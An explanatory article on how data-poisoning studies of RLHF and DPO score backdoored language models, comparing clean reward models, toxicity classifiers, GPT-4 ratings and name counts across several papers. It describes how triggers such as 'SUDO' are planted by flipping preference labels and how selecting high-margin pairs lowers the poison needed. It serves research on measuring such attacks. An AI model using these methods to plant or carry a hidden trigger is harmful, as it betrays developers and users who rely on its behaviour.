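# Toxicity Classifiers and Surrogate Reward Models as Scorers in RLHF Poisoning Studies

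## What are toxicity classifiers and reward models, and why do poisoning studies use them as scorers?

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or abusive, usually as a number between 0 and 1. A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and estimates, also as a number, how much people would like the reply. Publishers use toxicity classifiers to sort reader comments, and AI developers use reward models to train chatbots. Security researchers also use both to study poisoning attacks, in which someone corrupts part of a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers who stage such attacks have to decide whether the trained model has become harmful, and they usually base that decision on another model's scores. The scorer is whatever assigns the deciding score, whether a model, a fixed rule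 or a person, and the reliability of an attack result depends on the scorer's accuracy.

### The RLHF pipeline and where poison gets in

The attacks in question target reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method starts from a language model that a developer has already trained on a large body of general text, the pretraining stage. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, split the rest into four steps:

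1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer trains the model on example conversations so that good replies become more probable. The resulting model answers in the right format but unreliably.
2. Preference collection. The model writes two replies to the same prompt and a person picks the better one by some criterion, such as harmlessness. This yields a dataset of triples: prompt, chosen reply, rejected reply.
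3. Reward model training. The developer fits a reward model to the triples, so that chosen replies score higher than rejected ones.
4. Policy optimisation. The language model, from here on the policy, writes fresh replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy so as to raise its scores.

In step four no person looks at the replies. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write the step as a search for the policy $\pi$ that does best on

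$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a reply and $r$ the reward model. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without this penalty, the policy could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

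Most of the attacks plant a backdoor. The attacker picks a trigger word or phrase and tries to make the model misbehave only when a prompt contains it. Outsiders supply data at several points in the pipeline, and an attacker can poison the data at each one. At the SFT step, an attacker can replace refusals with harmful answers on triggered prompts. At the preference step, a malicious annotator can add the trigger to a prompt and mark the more harmful reply as the better one. Rando and Tramèr studied this attack. The annotator doesn't control the replies or scores in step four, but the poisoned prompts reappear there if the developer reuses them. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker is an ordinary user who labels nothing but whose prompts the developer collects for step four. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies poison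 placed in the pretraining text, before the four steps begin.

Many developers depart from this recipe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so a researcher who wants to score a DPO-trained model with a reward model has to find or train one for that purpose. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward model is replaced by an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or whether code runs. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data is enough to implant a trigger in this setting too. The phrase "deployed reward model", for whatever a developer trains its own system against, is therefore a slight simplification, since the developer may use a mixture of reward models and checks.

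### How people's ratings become a toxicity score

Much of what researchers mean by toxicity comes from Perspective API, a service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The service also separately scores insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes.

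Building such a classifier requires comments that people have already judged. The best-known collection comes from Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) describes how crowd raters labeled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Ten annotators rated each comment, though some comments had more than a hundred. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) gives the label as the fraction of annotators who judged the comment toxic. If seven out of ten do, the label is 0.7. Just under 8% of the roughly two million comments count as toxic.

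The developer then trains a neural network to predict the label from the words of the comment. Given a new text, the network outputs a number from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no answer requires a cut-off. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) sets it at 0.5 for the human labels. A comment asking who would read a book by a woman has a label of 0.83 and counts as toxic, while a question about why someone assumed that the nurses in a story were women has a label of 0.0 and does not. The label records how many people objected to a comment, not how bad it is, so mild rudeness that every rater notices can get a higher label than a veiled threat that half of them miss.

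Chatbots can also give harmful help in polite language, such as a courteous explanation of how to break into a neighbour's shed, which was mostly not a problem in comment sections. Moderation models are meant for such cases. They take a prompt and a reply and assign them to categories of harm, including harmful help. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models' definitions of harm come from different places. OpenAI's moderation endpoint uses a fixed list of thirteen categories. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which have downloadable weights, instead take a written policy as part of their input, so whoever runs them decides what counts as harm.

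### How a reward model learns from pairs

Nobody gives a reward model a target number to predict. Its training data contain only choices between two replies, and the usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons in which the chance that people prefer one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt $x$ the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

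$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{chosen}) - r(x, \text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. The loss is small when that probability is high. If the chosen reply scores 2 points above the rejected one, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the rejected reply scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13.

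The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score, or a different constant for each prompt, would leave it unchanged. A reward of 1.3 therefore has no meaning on its own, there is no natural threshold below which a reply is harmful, and the loss does not make scores on unrelated prompts comparable. Researchers therefore compare scores for the same set of prompts, either with and without the trigger or from a clean and a poisoned model.

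The formula also shows why flipped labels work. When an annotator marks the harmful reply as preferred on triggered prompts, raising that reply's score lowers the loss. After a successful attack, the reward model ranks replies as usual when the trigger is absent and reverses the ranking when it is present. This model can't be used to judge the attack, because it would score the backdoored replies highly. Researchers therefore need a clean reward model, trained without poisoned data. Sanderson and colleagues train theirs from the same base model as the policy. Rando and Tramèr also use a clean reward model, and they remove the trigger from the prompt before scoring.

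### One prompt, three jobs

A single classifier can serve several purposes in a study, as an invented example shows. Suppose the trigger is the word "marigold", and a prompt ending in that word asks what to tell a neighbour who keeps blocking the drive. One reply suggests politely asking him to move the car, and another calls him a worthless idiot. A toxicity classifier gives the polite reply a score of 0.02 and the abusive reply 0.95.

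The developer can use the classifier as the reward that trains the victim model. If the reward is one minus the toxicity score, the polite reply gets a reward of 0.98 and the abusive one 0.05, so training pushes the policy towards politeness. The attacker can use the same classifier as a filter, testing candidate prompts on a freely available model and submitting those that draw toxic replies. After training, the researcher can use it to measure the result by adding "marigold" to prompts the model has never seen and averaging the toxicity scores of its replies. Chen and colleagues used text classifiers for all three purposes, but not the same classifier throughout. If the same classifier both selects the data and measures the outcome, it will make the same mistakes in both.

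The term "surrogate reward model" has two different uses. An attacker who can reach a commercial system only through its public interface does not know which outputs its reward model scores highly, so the attacker uses a public model as a guess. Chen and colleagues use the term in this sense, for a classifier of offensive language that helps to select prompts. Researchers, by contrast, use a surrogate to score the finished model when the deployed reward model is unavailable or human judges are too expensive.

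A bad surrogate does far more damage when a researcher uses it to measure an attack than when an attacker relies on it. The attacker's error makes the attack less effective, which a sound measurement will show, but the researcher's error makes the reported result wrong and may not be detectable from the results. A surrogate could also be a good substitute for a deployed reward model and a bad one for human judgement, or the reverse. The first task requires it to favour the same replies as the deployed model, even where that model has blind spots, while the second requires it to rank replies by harm as careful people would.

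### Why researchers automate the scoring

The simplest reason to use automated scorers is the number of judgements a study needs. Rando and Tramèr evaluated their models on 224 prompts, each with and without the trigger. At that rate, ten models produce 4,480 replies, which would require 44,800 judgements with ten raters per reply, as for the Civil Comments labels. Each new poisoning rate or training run adds thousands more. Rando and Tramèr call the collection of human annotations for RLHF "very costly" and used an existing public dataset for their preferences. People can still do some of the scoring. Sanderson and colleagues counted harmful replies by manual inspection and also used the clean reward model to see how the overall distributions of scores shifted.

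Researchers also use these scorers because they are convenient. Perspective API is free and returns a single number in about a tenth of a second. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training text. Another group can also repeat an automatic score as long as the same scorer exists, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the end of Perspective API's service at December 31, 2026.

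### Attack success rate and stealth

The headline number in most poisoning studies is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. In the notation of Sanderson and colleagues,

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}}\big[\pi_{\text{final}}(\mathcal{T}(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$ is the set of test prompts, $\mathcal{T}$ adds the trigger and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of undesirable behaviours. The formula is silent on how anyone finds out whether a reply belongs to $\mathcal{B}$. That is the scorer's work, and with a toxicity classifier it comes down to a cut-off.

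*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 65 papers, defines attack success rate (ASR) without a cut-off. Each reply gets a score between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity, and the ASR is the average. This keeps information that a yes-or-no score discards, but very different models can have the same average. An average of 0.3 may mean that three in ten replies are highly toxic and the rest harmless, or that every reply is mildly toxic. It is safer to use "ASR" only for the share of replies that pass a cut-off, and to report this measure as an average score.

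An ASR should be reported with a baseline, since an unpoisoned model may also produce the occasional harmful reply, and with the training stage at which it was measured. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in their SFT data, about 90 examples, and measured an ASR above 90% immediately after SFT. Clean PPO or clean DPO then reduced the ASR to nearly zero, so a measurement taken only at that point would have suggested that the backdoor was gone. The backdoor returned when the preference data were also poisoned, although in the PPO pipeline poisoning the preferences alone had little effect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a case in which the ASR rose after fine-tuning. In one test of its largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the ASR was 1.1% after pretraining, 16.2% after fine-tuning and 12.5% after the final round of reinforcement learning.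 The same pipeline without poison gave 0.0% at every stage.

The attacker also wants stealth, meaning that the poisoned model should behave like a normal one when the trigger is absent. Fendley and colleagues found that some papers instead use "stealth" for poisoned data that are hard to detect, and others for poisoning only a small fraction of the data, and they propose separate names for these properties. Studies also differ in how they measure normal behaviour on untriggered prompts. Sanderson and colleagues check whether the clean reward model's scores on such prompts have shifted from those of an unpoisoned baseline. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* counts how often the attacker's payload appears on clean prompts, and reports it in at most 0.02% of samples before post-training and in none afterward.

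Researchers can search outputs for a specific payload, but they need a scorer to detect general harmfulness, and they then use the same scorer to measure both ASR and stealth. If the scorer misses politely worded harmful advice, it will miss it with or without the trigger, so the attack will seem weaker than it is and the model's ordinary behaviour will seem less harmful than it is.

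## How do studies score poisoned models with a clean reward model?

Rando and Tramèr tested the reward model and the policy separately, because poisoned preferences can corrupt a reward model without changing what the policy trained with it writes. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt the reward model's scores on triggered prompts, while the policy began to produce harmful text only at about 5%.

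### Testing the reward model, then the policy

The data came from a public Anthropic collection of about 42,500 conversations, in which people tried to get harmful replies from a language model and marked the less harmful of two replies. To imitate a malicious annotator, Rando and Tramèr added the trigger "SUDO" to the end of each prompt in a random share of the conversations and swapped the labels. A poisoning rate of 0.5% corresponds to 212 conversations.

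They trained reward models on this data and measured ranking accuracy on about 2,200 held-out pairs. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the reply that people preferred a higher reward than the reply they rejected. The reward models with 7 billion parameters gave these results:

| Share of data poisoned | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
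| none | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning barely changes accuracy without the trigger, so a developer who checked the reward model only on ordinary pairs would find nothing wrong. A reward model that normally ranks 74% of pairs correctly would still score 26% if the trigger reversed every ranking, because the pairs it normally gets wrong would become right. The 28.2% accuracy on triggered pairs at 5% poisoning is therefore close to a complete reversal. The 42.5% at 0.5% poisoning corresponds to a reversal on roughly two pairs in three, if right and wrong rankings are equally likely to flip. The 13-billion-parameter reward models behaved similarly, with 45.1% at 0.5% poisoning and 28.7% at 5%.

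Ranking accuracy does not measure how far apart the two rewards in a pair are, so Rando and Tramèr also compared this margin with and without the trigger. In a clean reward model, the two margins are positively correlated. As the poisoning rate grows, the correlation turns negative, so the trigger also reverses the pairs that the reward model otherwise ranks by the widest margins.

The policy then answered the 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed reply per prompt. The clean 7B reward model, which has 73% accuracy in the table, scored every reply against the prompt without its trigger, so any difference in reward comes from the replies alone. A backdoor shows up as lower rewards overall for triggered prompts than for the same prompts without the trigger.

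Two baselines support this reading. Adding "SUDO" to the prompts of an unpoisoned model left its rewards unchanged, so the word isn't a jailbreak by itself. Models given only supervised fine-tuning, on data poisoned at 5% and 10%, also showed no general backdoor on the test prompts. After PPO, a gap between the two sets of rewards appeared at 5% poisoning and widened at 10%, for policies of both sizes. A weaker backdoor appeared at 3% after two passes of PPO, or after one pass when all the poisoned prompts were about murder. The backdoor from the murder prompts barely extended to other topics.

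At poisoning rates between 0.5% and 4%, the trigger reverses most of the reward model's rankings, but the policy's behavior doesn't change. Rando and Tramèr attribute this to PPO, in which the policy has to generate a harmful reply on its own before the reward model can reward it. More poisoned data helps the attack by making the corrupted reward model more confident and by giving the policy more triggered prompts on which it might generate a harmful reply.

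Rando and Tramèr based the 5% figure on a comparison of reward distributions. They did not set a cut-off for a successful attack or compute a success rate. The comparison also used only 224 prompts, so a backdoor that worked once in a hundred attempts would change about two replies, too few to shift the distribution visibly. It is safer to read 5% as the poisoning rate at which the backdoor becomes common than as the rate at which it first appears.

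### Replies of three dots

Rando and Tramèr report that the average reward on prompts without the trigger is preserved as poisoning increases, which they connect with the attacker's wish to avoid detection. Their appendix prints replies to eight random prompts, with and without the trigger, and in these samples the models poisoned at 10% behave so abnormally that a tester would notice after trying a handful of such prompts. Without the trigger, the 7B model answers all eight prompts with only "...", and the 13B model does so for seven. At 1% poisoning, the reply to most of the same prompts is "Please don't do this."

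The average reward failed to reflect the change, probably because the scorer was trained on pairs in which people picked the less harmful reply, and three dots are about as harmless as a reply can get. This is an inference, since the samples have no individual scores. It fits the behavior of the unpoisoned 7B policy, though, which answers six of the eight prompts with "Sorry, what?" after training against a clean reward model, since rewarding only harmlessness does little to encourage useful replies.

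Rando and Tramèr acknowledge empty replies as one of the failures of a brittle training process, and they had already added examples of degenerate text to the reward model's training data as rejected replies. They also suspected that training for harmlessness alone might teach the policy to abstain, so they tested rewarding helpfulness as well, at 3% poisoning, and found no effect on how well the backdoor generalised. They think the main result stands because the models do maximise the reward they were given. That reasonably defends the claim that the backdoor exists, but not the claim that it is stealthy. A steady average score shows that untriggered replies have not become more harmful by the scorer's measure, which can be true even if the model stops answering.

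The triggered replies also suggest that a wider reward gap does not always mean a stronger attack. The gap is wider at 10% poisoning than at 5%, but six of the 13B model's eight triggered replies at 10% merely agree to the request, with phrases such as "Got it!" or "Sure thing!". At 5%, the same model answered most of the questions with something specific, if brief, though it sometimes only acknowledged the request. Asked for a senator's home address, it replied "Sure, here it is!" and stopped. A low reward for cheerful agreement to a harmful request is reasonable, but Rando and Tramèr present the backdoor as a way to obtain arbitrary harmful content, and "Sure thing!" contains none. A scorer built to measure usable harmful help might well have put the 5% model above the 10% model.

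### A learned preference and a generated reply

So far there have been two things to measure, the reward model's ranking of a pair and the text that the policy writes. A third is the policy's own preference, meaning which of two given replies it makes more probable. This matters most for DPO, which has no separate reward model. It uses the same loss as reward-model training but replaces the reward with

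$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The loss falls whenever the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. It does not require the chosen reply to become likely.

In an appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) show how far preference and output can diverge. Most of their paper concerns supervised fine-tuning on poisoned datasets that also raise a model's benchmark scores, where attack success rates on new prompts ranged from 82% to 100%. For the appendix, they used DPO instead and poisoned 10% of the preference pairs. The trigger was the subject of artificial intelligence rather than a code word. In each poisoned pair, the chosen reply took a negative stance towards AI, and the rejected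 reply gave similar information without that stance.

To test whether the models had learned the preference, Wu and colleagues computed

$$m(x) = \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}$$

for each poisoned pair and counted how often it was positive. They also measured how often the models expressed the negative stance in their own replies to held-out prompts about AI.

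| Model | Poisoned reply preferred, before and after DPO | Attack success rate, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

The model that learned the preference more completely showed the behaviour less. This can happen because any particular reply of several sentences has a tiny probability, since thousands of other wordings are possible. Suppose, as an invented example, that before training the chosen reply has a probability of one in a trillion and the rejected reply one in a billion. If training raises the chosen reply to one in a hundred billion and lowers the rejected reply to one in ten trillion, $m(x)$ goes from −6.9 to +4.6. The preference has reversed, but the policy will still almost never write either reply. Its output depends on all the other wordings, whose probabilities the training affects only indirectly.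 Wu and colleagues tentatively offer a similar explanation, that DPO optimises a relative preference while supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the target text.

Wu and colleagues measured the preference on pairs from the training data but the behaviour on new prompts, so their comparison changes both the measure and the data. Some of the shortfall may come from models that memorised the poisoned pairs without learning a general rule, and some from models that learned a general preference but did not express it in their generated text. Computing $m(x)$ on held-out pairs would separate these two causes. The appendix also does not identify the person or model that judged whether a reply was negative about AI. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the difference between 30% and 7% may partly reflect chance in training.

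Even so, the result means that researchers can't infer harmful output just from finding that poisoned data has reversed a reward model's rankings or a policy's preferences. The reversal may cause harmful output, but researchers still have to examine the output to know whether it is harmful.

### A reward gap and a GPT-4 rating for DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, scored model output in two ways. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with DPO, using the same Anthropic data and label-swapping attack as Rando and Tramèr. They trained a clean reward model from Llama 2 7B only to score the results. On 200 test prompts, they defined the poison score as the difference in reward between a model's replies with and without the trigger, with higher values meaning more harm under the trigger. They also asked GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness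 of replies from 1 to 5.

Their headline claim is that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough for DPO, where PPO needs at least 4%. The 0.5% applies to examples that the attacker has selected. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean DPO policy, ranked the preference pairs by the difference in $\hat r$ between the chosen and rejected replies, and poisoned the pairs at the top. For Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data, random and selected poisoning compare as follows:

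| Share poisoned | Random: reward gap | Random: GPT-4 rating | Selected: reward gap | Selected: GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.26 | 2.46 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.20 | 2.95 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 3.43 | 5.55 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 2.93 | 5.80 | 4.32 |

Random poisoning has almost no effect on DPO at 1% and a clear effect at 4%, close to what Rando and Tramèr found for PPO. The lower threshold therefore comes from selecting the examples. Selection seems to help more with DPO than with PPO, since Rando and Tramèr gained little when they used their clean reward model to choose the most harmful conversations. Training length also matters. After two passes instead of five, the selected attack at 0.5% had a reward gap of only 0.78 and a GPT-4 rating of 2.09, while most of the PPO runs used for comparison lasted a single pass. On Mistral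 7B, selected poisoning at 0.5% never produced a gap above 1.87, compared with more than 6 at 4%.

Whether a 0.5% poisoning rate is "enough" depends on how large the gap must be for a model to count as poisoned, and Pathmanathan and colleagues set no threshold. They say in one place that PPO needs at least 4% and in another that it needs 3–4%, while Rando and Tramèr write 5%. All three are defensible readings of Rando and Tramèr's result, which has no cut-off either.

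Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the two scorers as consistent, but the scores agree much more closely at the extremes than in between. Their results for Llama 2 7B cover forty combinations of five poisoning rates, two ways of choosing examples and four training lengths. The GPT-4 rating lies between 1.72 and 2.45 wherever the reward gap is below 1, and is 3.98 or higher wherever the gap exceeds 4.5. In the middle range, with 5% random poisoning, the GPT-4 rating is 2.93 after two, four and five passes, while the reward gap doubles from 2.12 to 4.26. In the table above, the 5% random attack also did more damage than the 4% one by reward gap but less by GPT-4 rating.

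Part of the explanation is that the reward gap subtracts the score of the reply without the trigger, while the GPT-4 rating involves no subtraction. If further training makes the untriggered replies safer, the gap widens even though the triggered replies are no worse. If a study also reported the average scores for triggered and untriggered replies separately, readers could see which had changed. Models with practically no reward gap still average about 2 out of 5 on the GPT-4 rating, give or take a few tenths, so the rating of 2.09 after two passes at 0.5% is no sign of a backdoor.

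### Counting names and scoring qualities

A learned scorer isn't always necessary. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, poisoned 22 language models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly through DPO, and matched the scorer to the claim:

| Claim | Scorer |
|---|---|
| Triggered replies mention a chosen name | Count of replies that contain the name |
| The model speaks well or badly of the name | Sentiment classifier |
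| The attack leaves the model's other qualities intact | GPT-4o-mini, choosing the better of two replies |
| Triggered replies are worse in a chosen quality | ArmoRM, an open reward model with a separate score for each quality |

In the content-injection attack, the attacker wants the model to mention "Tesla", "Trump", "Starbucks" or "immigration" whenever a prompt ends with "What do you think?". Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini add the term to preferred replies and poisoned 3% of the training data this way. Attack success is the share of triggered replies that mention the term, minus the share for a clean model, so anyone with the same replies would get the same figure. For Llama-3-8b and "Trump", the poisoned model used the term in 7,397 of 8,552 replies and the clean model in 36, which gives 86.07%.

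This certainty is useful because the results vary widely. Average success across the four names ranged from 0.67% for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9% for Qwen-1.5-14b. On Llama-3-8b, success for "Tesla" rose from 5.61% to 96.57% when Fu and colleagues changed the trigger to "SUDO". Because the score is a count of names, differences this large have to come from the models and the attack. If a reward model had scored the outputs, a reader might suspect that the scorer had caused them.

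A count can also pick up weak effects. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency rises roughly linearly with the rate. For "Tesla" in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the fitted line is $\log f = 93.94\,r - 7.22$, where $r$ is the fraction of poisoned data, so each extra percentage point multiplies the frequency by about 2.6. Growth of this kind has no threshold, but it would appear to have one if only effects above a certain size could be detected. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor may or may not grow in the same way, because their attack, training method and scorer were all different.

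The counts are also relevant to the gap between preference and output. When Fu and colleagues moved the poison from preference learning to supervised fine-tuning, average success rose from 3.59% to 86.40% in Phi-2 and from 42.52% to 95.33% in Llama-3-8b. This supports Wu and colleagues' explanation for their weak DPO results. However, Qwen-1.5-14b reached 81.9% with DPO alone, so poisoned preferences can largely carry over into generated text in some models.

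The count shows only whether a name is present. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attack could serve as propaganda, which depends on what the replies say about the name, so they used a sentiment classifier. It labelled 46% of Llama-3-8b's "Tesla" replies positive, 41% neutral and 13% negative.

One study checked for side effects by asking GPT-4o-mini which of two replies to a triggered prompt was more helpful or more harmless. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 5 percentage points. The choice of opponent made a larger difference. Against the dataset's reference replies, clean Phi-2 won 64% of the harmlessness comparisons and Phi-2 with the "Trump" backdoor won 66%, which suggests no damage. Against clean Phi-2, with the same judge, the backdoored model won only 32%, which suggests a loss of harmlessness.

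The alignment-deterioration attack targets a quality such as helpfulness or honesty, which a text search cannot detect. Fu and colleagues swapped the labels on 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset, choosing pairs that were close in overall quality but far apart in the target quality. They again report "attack success", but here it means the clean model's average ArmoRM score minus that of the poisoned model with the trigger. A value of 50 is therefore a fall of 50 points on the reward model's scale, whereas in the name-counting experiment it means that half of all replies changed.

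Across the 22 models, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points and honesty scores by 0.2 to 12. Fu and colleagues conclude that honesty and truthfulness are more resilient than helpfulness. The poison was about equally strong in each case, since the swapped replies differed by roughly two points in the dataset's own ratings of the target quality. But a reward model can detect an unhelpful reply from its wording, while it may miss a dishonest one if it lacks the relevant facts. A small drop in the honesty score could therefore mean that the attack had little effect on honesty or that ArmoRM failed to detect the effect, and we can't tell which from ArmoRM scores alone.

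Only a smaller experiment in the benchmark targets harmlessness by poisoning preferences, as Rando and Tramèr did. On the Anthropic data, Llama-2-7b's safety score from ArmoRM dropped by 22.7 points after DPO and 15.9 points after IPO, a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting.

Fu and colleagues also tried to defend against the UltraFeedback attack by using Llama Guard, a moderation model, to remove unsafe replies before ArmoRM scored the rest. With this filter, the attack still lowered Llama-3-8b's helpfulness by 47.51 points, compared with 47.96 without it. They suggest that Llama Guard mainly detects safety problems and doesn't measure other qualities. If they had scored the attack by counting the replies Llama Guard flagged, they would probably have recorded it as a failure.

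## How do studies score poisoned models with toxicity and other text classifiers?

A toxicity classifier seems easier to use as a scorer than a reward model. A toxicity score of 0.9 should mean much the same for any text, so a researcher can score a single reply without comparing it with another. The researcher still has to combine hundreds of scores into a result. Some studies average them, some count the replies above a cut-off, and some plot the whole distribution. This choice can determine whether the same replies look like a strong attack or a failed one.

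### Five classifiers in one experiment

Chen and colleagues tested whether ordinary users could poison a chatbot through their prompts alone. The attacker wants toxic replies whenever a prompt contains a chosen name, which is a political figure's in the main experiments. The study compares two sources of poisoned prompts. The selection attack picks existing text that draws toxic but highly rewarded replies from GPT-2, a small public model. The generation attack optimises prompts until GPT-2 reproduces a chosen toxic sentence. If the developer's reward model also scores such replies highly, training reinforces them.

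Text classifiers do all the judging. All five are adapted from BERT or its relatives, small language models that researchers often retrain for classification.

| Classifier | What it detects | Job in the study |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, adapted on tweets | Offensive language | Surrogate that helps the attacker choose prompts |
| RoBERTa, from Meta | Hate speech | The victim's reward model in most experiments |
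| DistilBERT, adapted on Civil Comments | Toxic comments | The victim's reward model in one test |
| RoBERTa, sentiment version | Positive or negative tone | The victim's reward model in one test |
| BERT, adapted on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments | Toxic comments | Scorer of the finished model |

The BERT scorer is separate from the attacker's surrogate and the victims' reward models, which is a sensible precaution. Chen and colleagues randomly drew 700 comments that human raters had marked as toxic in the Jigsaw dataset. The trained model continued each comment for 100 tokens, with and without the name in the prompt. The scorer rated the continuations, and the paper reports the average score.

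Because every test prompt is a toxic comment, the scores measure how a model responds to abuse, not how it would answer an ordinary question about the politician. The prompts could also inflate the scores for the generation attack, which rewards the model for reproducing a sentence that its prompt already contains. The model may learn to repeat its prompt when the politician's name appears. A model that did only this would get high toxicity scores on these 700 prompts, even though its responses to harmless prompts would be harmless.

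Chen and colleagues checked the quality of the replies with perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Low perplexity doesn't rule out repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Running the same test on harmless prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Llama 2 with and without the name

The untouched chat version of Llama 2 7B had an average toxicity of 0.079 without the name and 0.074 with it. After training on partly poisoned prompts, the averages were as follows:

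| Share poisoned | Selection: without name | Selection: with name | Generation: without name | Generation: with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.079 | 0.203 | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.139 | 0.217 |

The largest effect in the table comes from the generation attack with the smallest dose of poison, 1%, where the name raises the average from 0.078 to 0.254. Luck in the choice of test prompts can't explain a gap that large, since the standard error of an average over 700 replies is below 0.02. But fifty times as much poison gave a lower average with the name, 0.217. Reinforcement learning is erratic enough for that to happen, and the result suggests that chance in training matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars that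 would show how much.

To keep the attack hidden, the attacker wants training to make the model less toxic whenever the name is absent, as it would without poison. In the table, eight of the ten poisoned models have toxicity scores above the untouched model's 0.079 when the name is absent, and the other two match it. The 1% generation attack has both the lowest score without the name and the highest score with it, so the headline result comes from the most favourable row on both measures. There is no Llama 2 model trained on clean prompts for comparison, so we can't tell whether the poison or the training itself raised the scores without the name.

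Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that the toxicity score is "up to two times higher" when the name is present, but in the body they report an increase of 226.9%, to about 3.3 times the original score. Most readers would take "two times higher" to mean double, which understates the result. Read literally, the phrase means an increase of 200%, which roughly agrees with the body.

Other percentages in the study are also hard to compare. The generation attack raises the score by nearly the same amount with the trigger "iPhone" (from 0.141 to 0.267) as with "USA" (from 0.243 to 0.361), but the study reports these as increases of 89.4% and 48.6%, which makes the first look almost twice as effective. For smaller models, the percentages are instead the difference between two scores multiplied by 100. The study reports the gap between 0.056 and 0.252 as 19.6%, while the method used for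 Llama 2 would give 350%.

### What an average conceals

If every reply scored either 0.05 or 0.95, an average of 0.078 would mean that about 3% of replies were toxic, and an average of 0.254 would mean about 23%. Out of 700 replies, the name would raise the number of toxic ones from 22 to 159, which would be a serious attack.

The reported average score of 0.254 with the name is compatible with any attack success rate from 0% to 51%. If every reply scored 0.078 without the name and 0.254 with it, none would reach the usual cut-off of 0.5, and the success rate would be zero in both conditions. The upper limit with the name is 51% because the share of replies that score 0.5 or more can't exceed twice the average.

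The first reading is probably more accurate, because the scorer was trained on yes-or-no labels, and classifiers trained that way tend to give scores near 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues could have settled the question by reporting the share of replies that scored above 0.5 along with the average.

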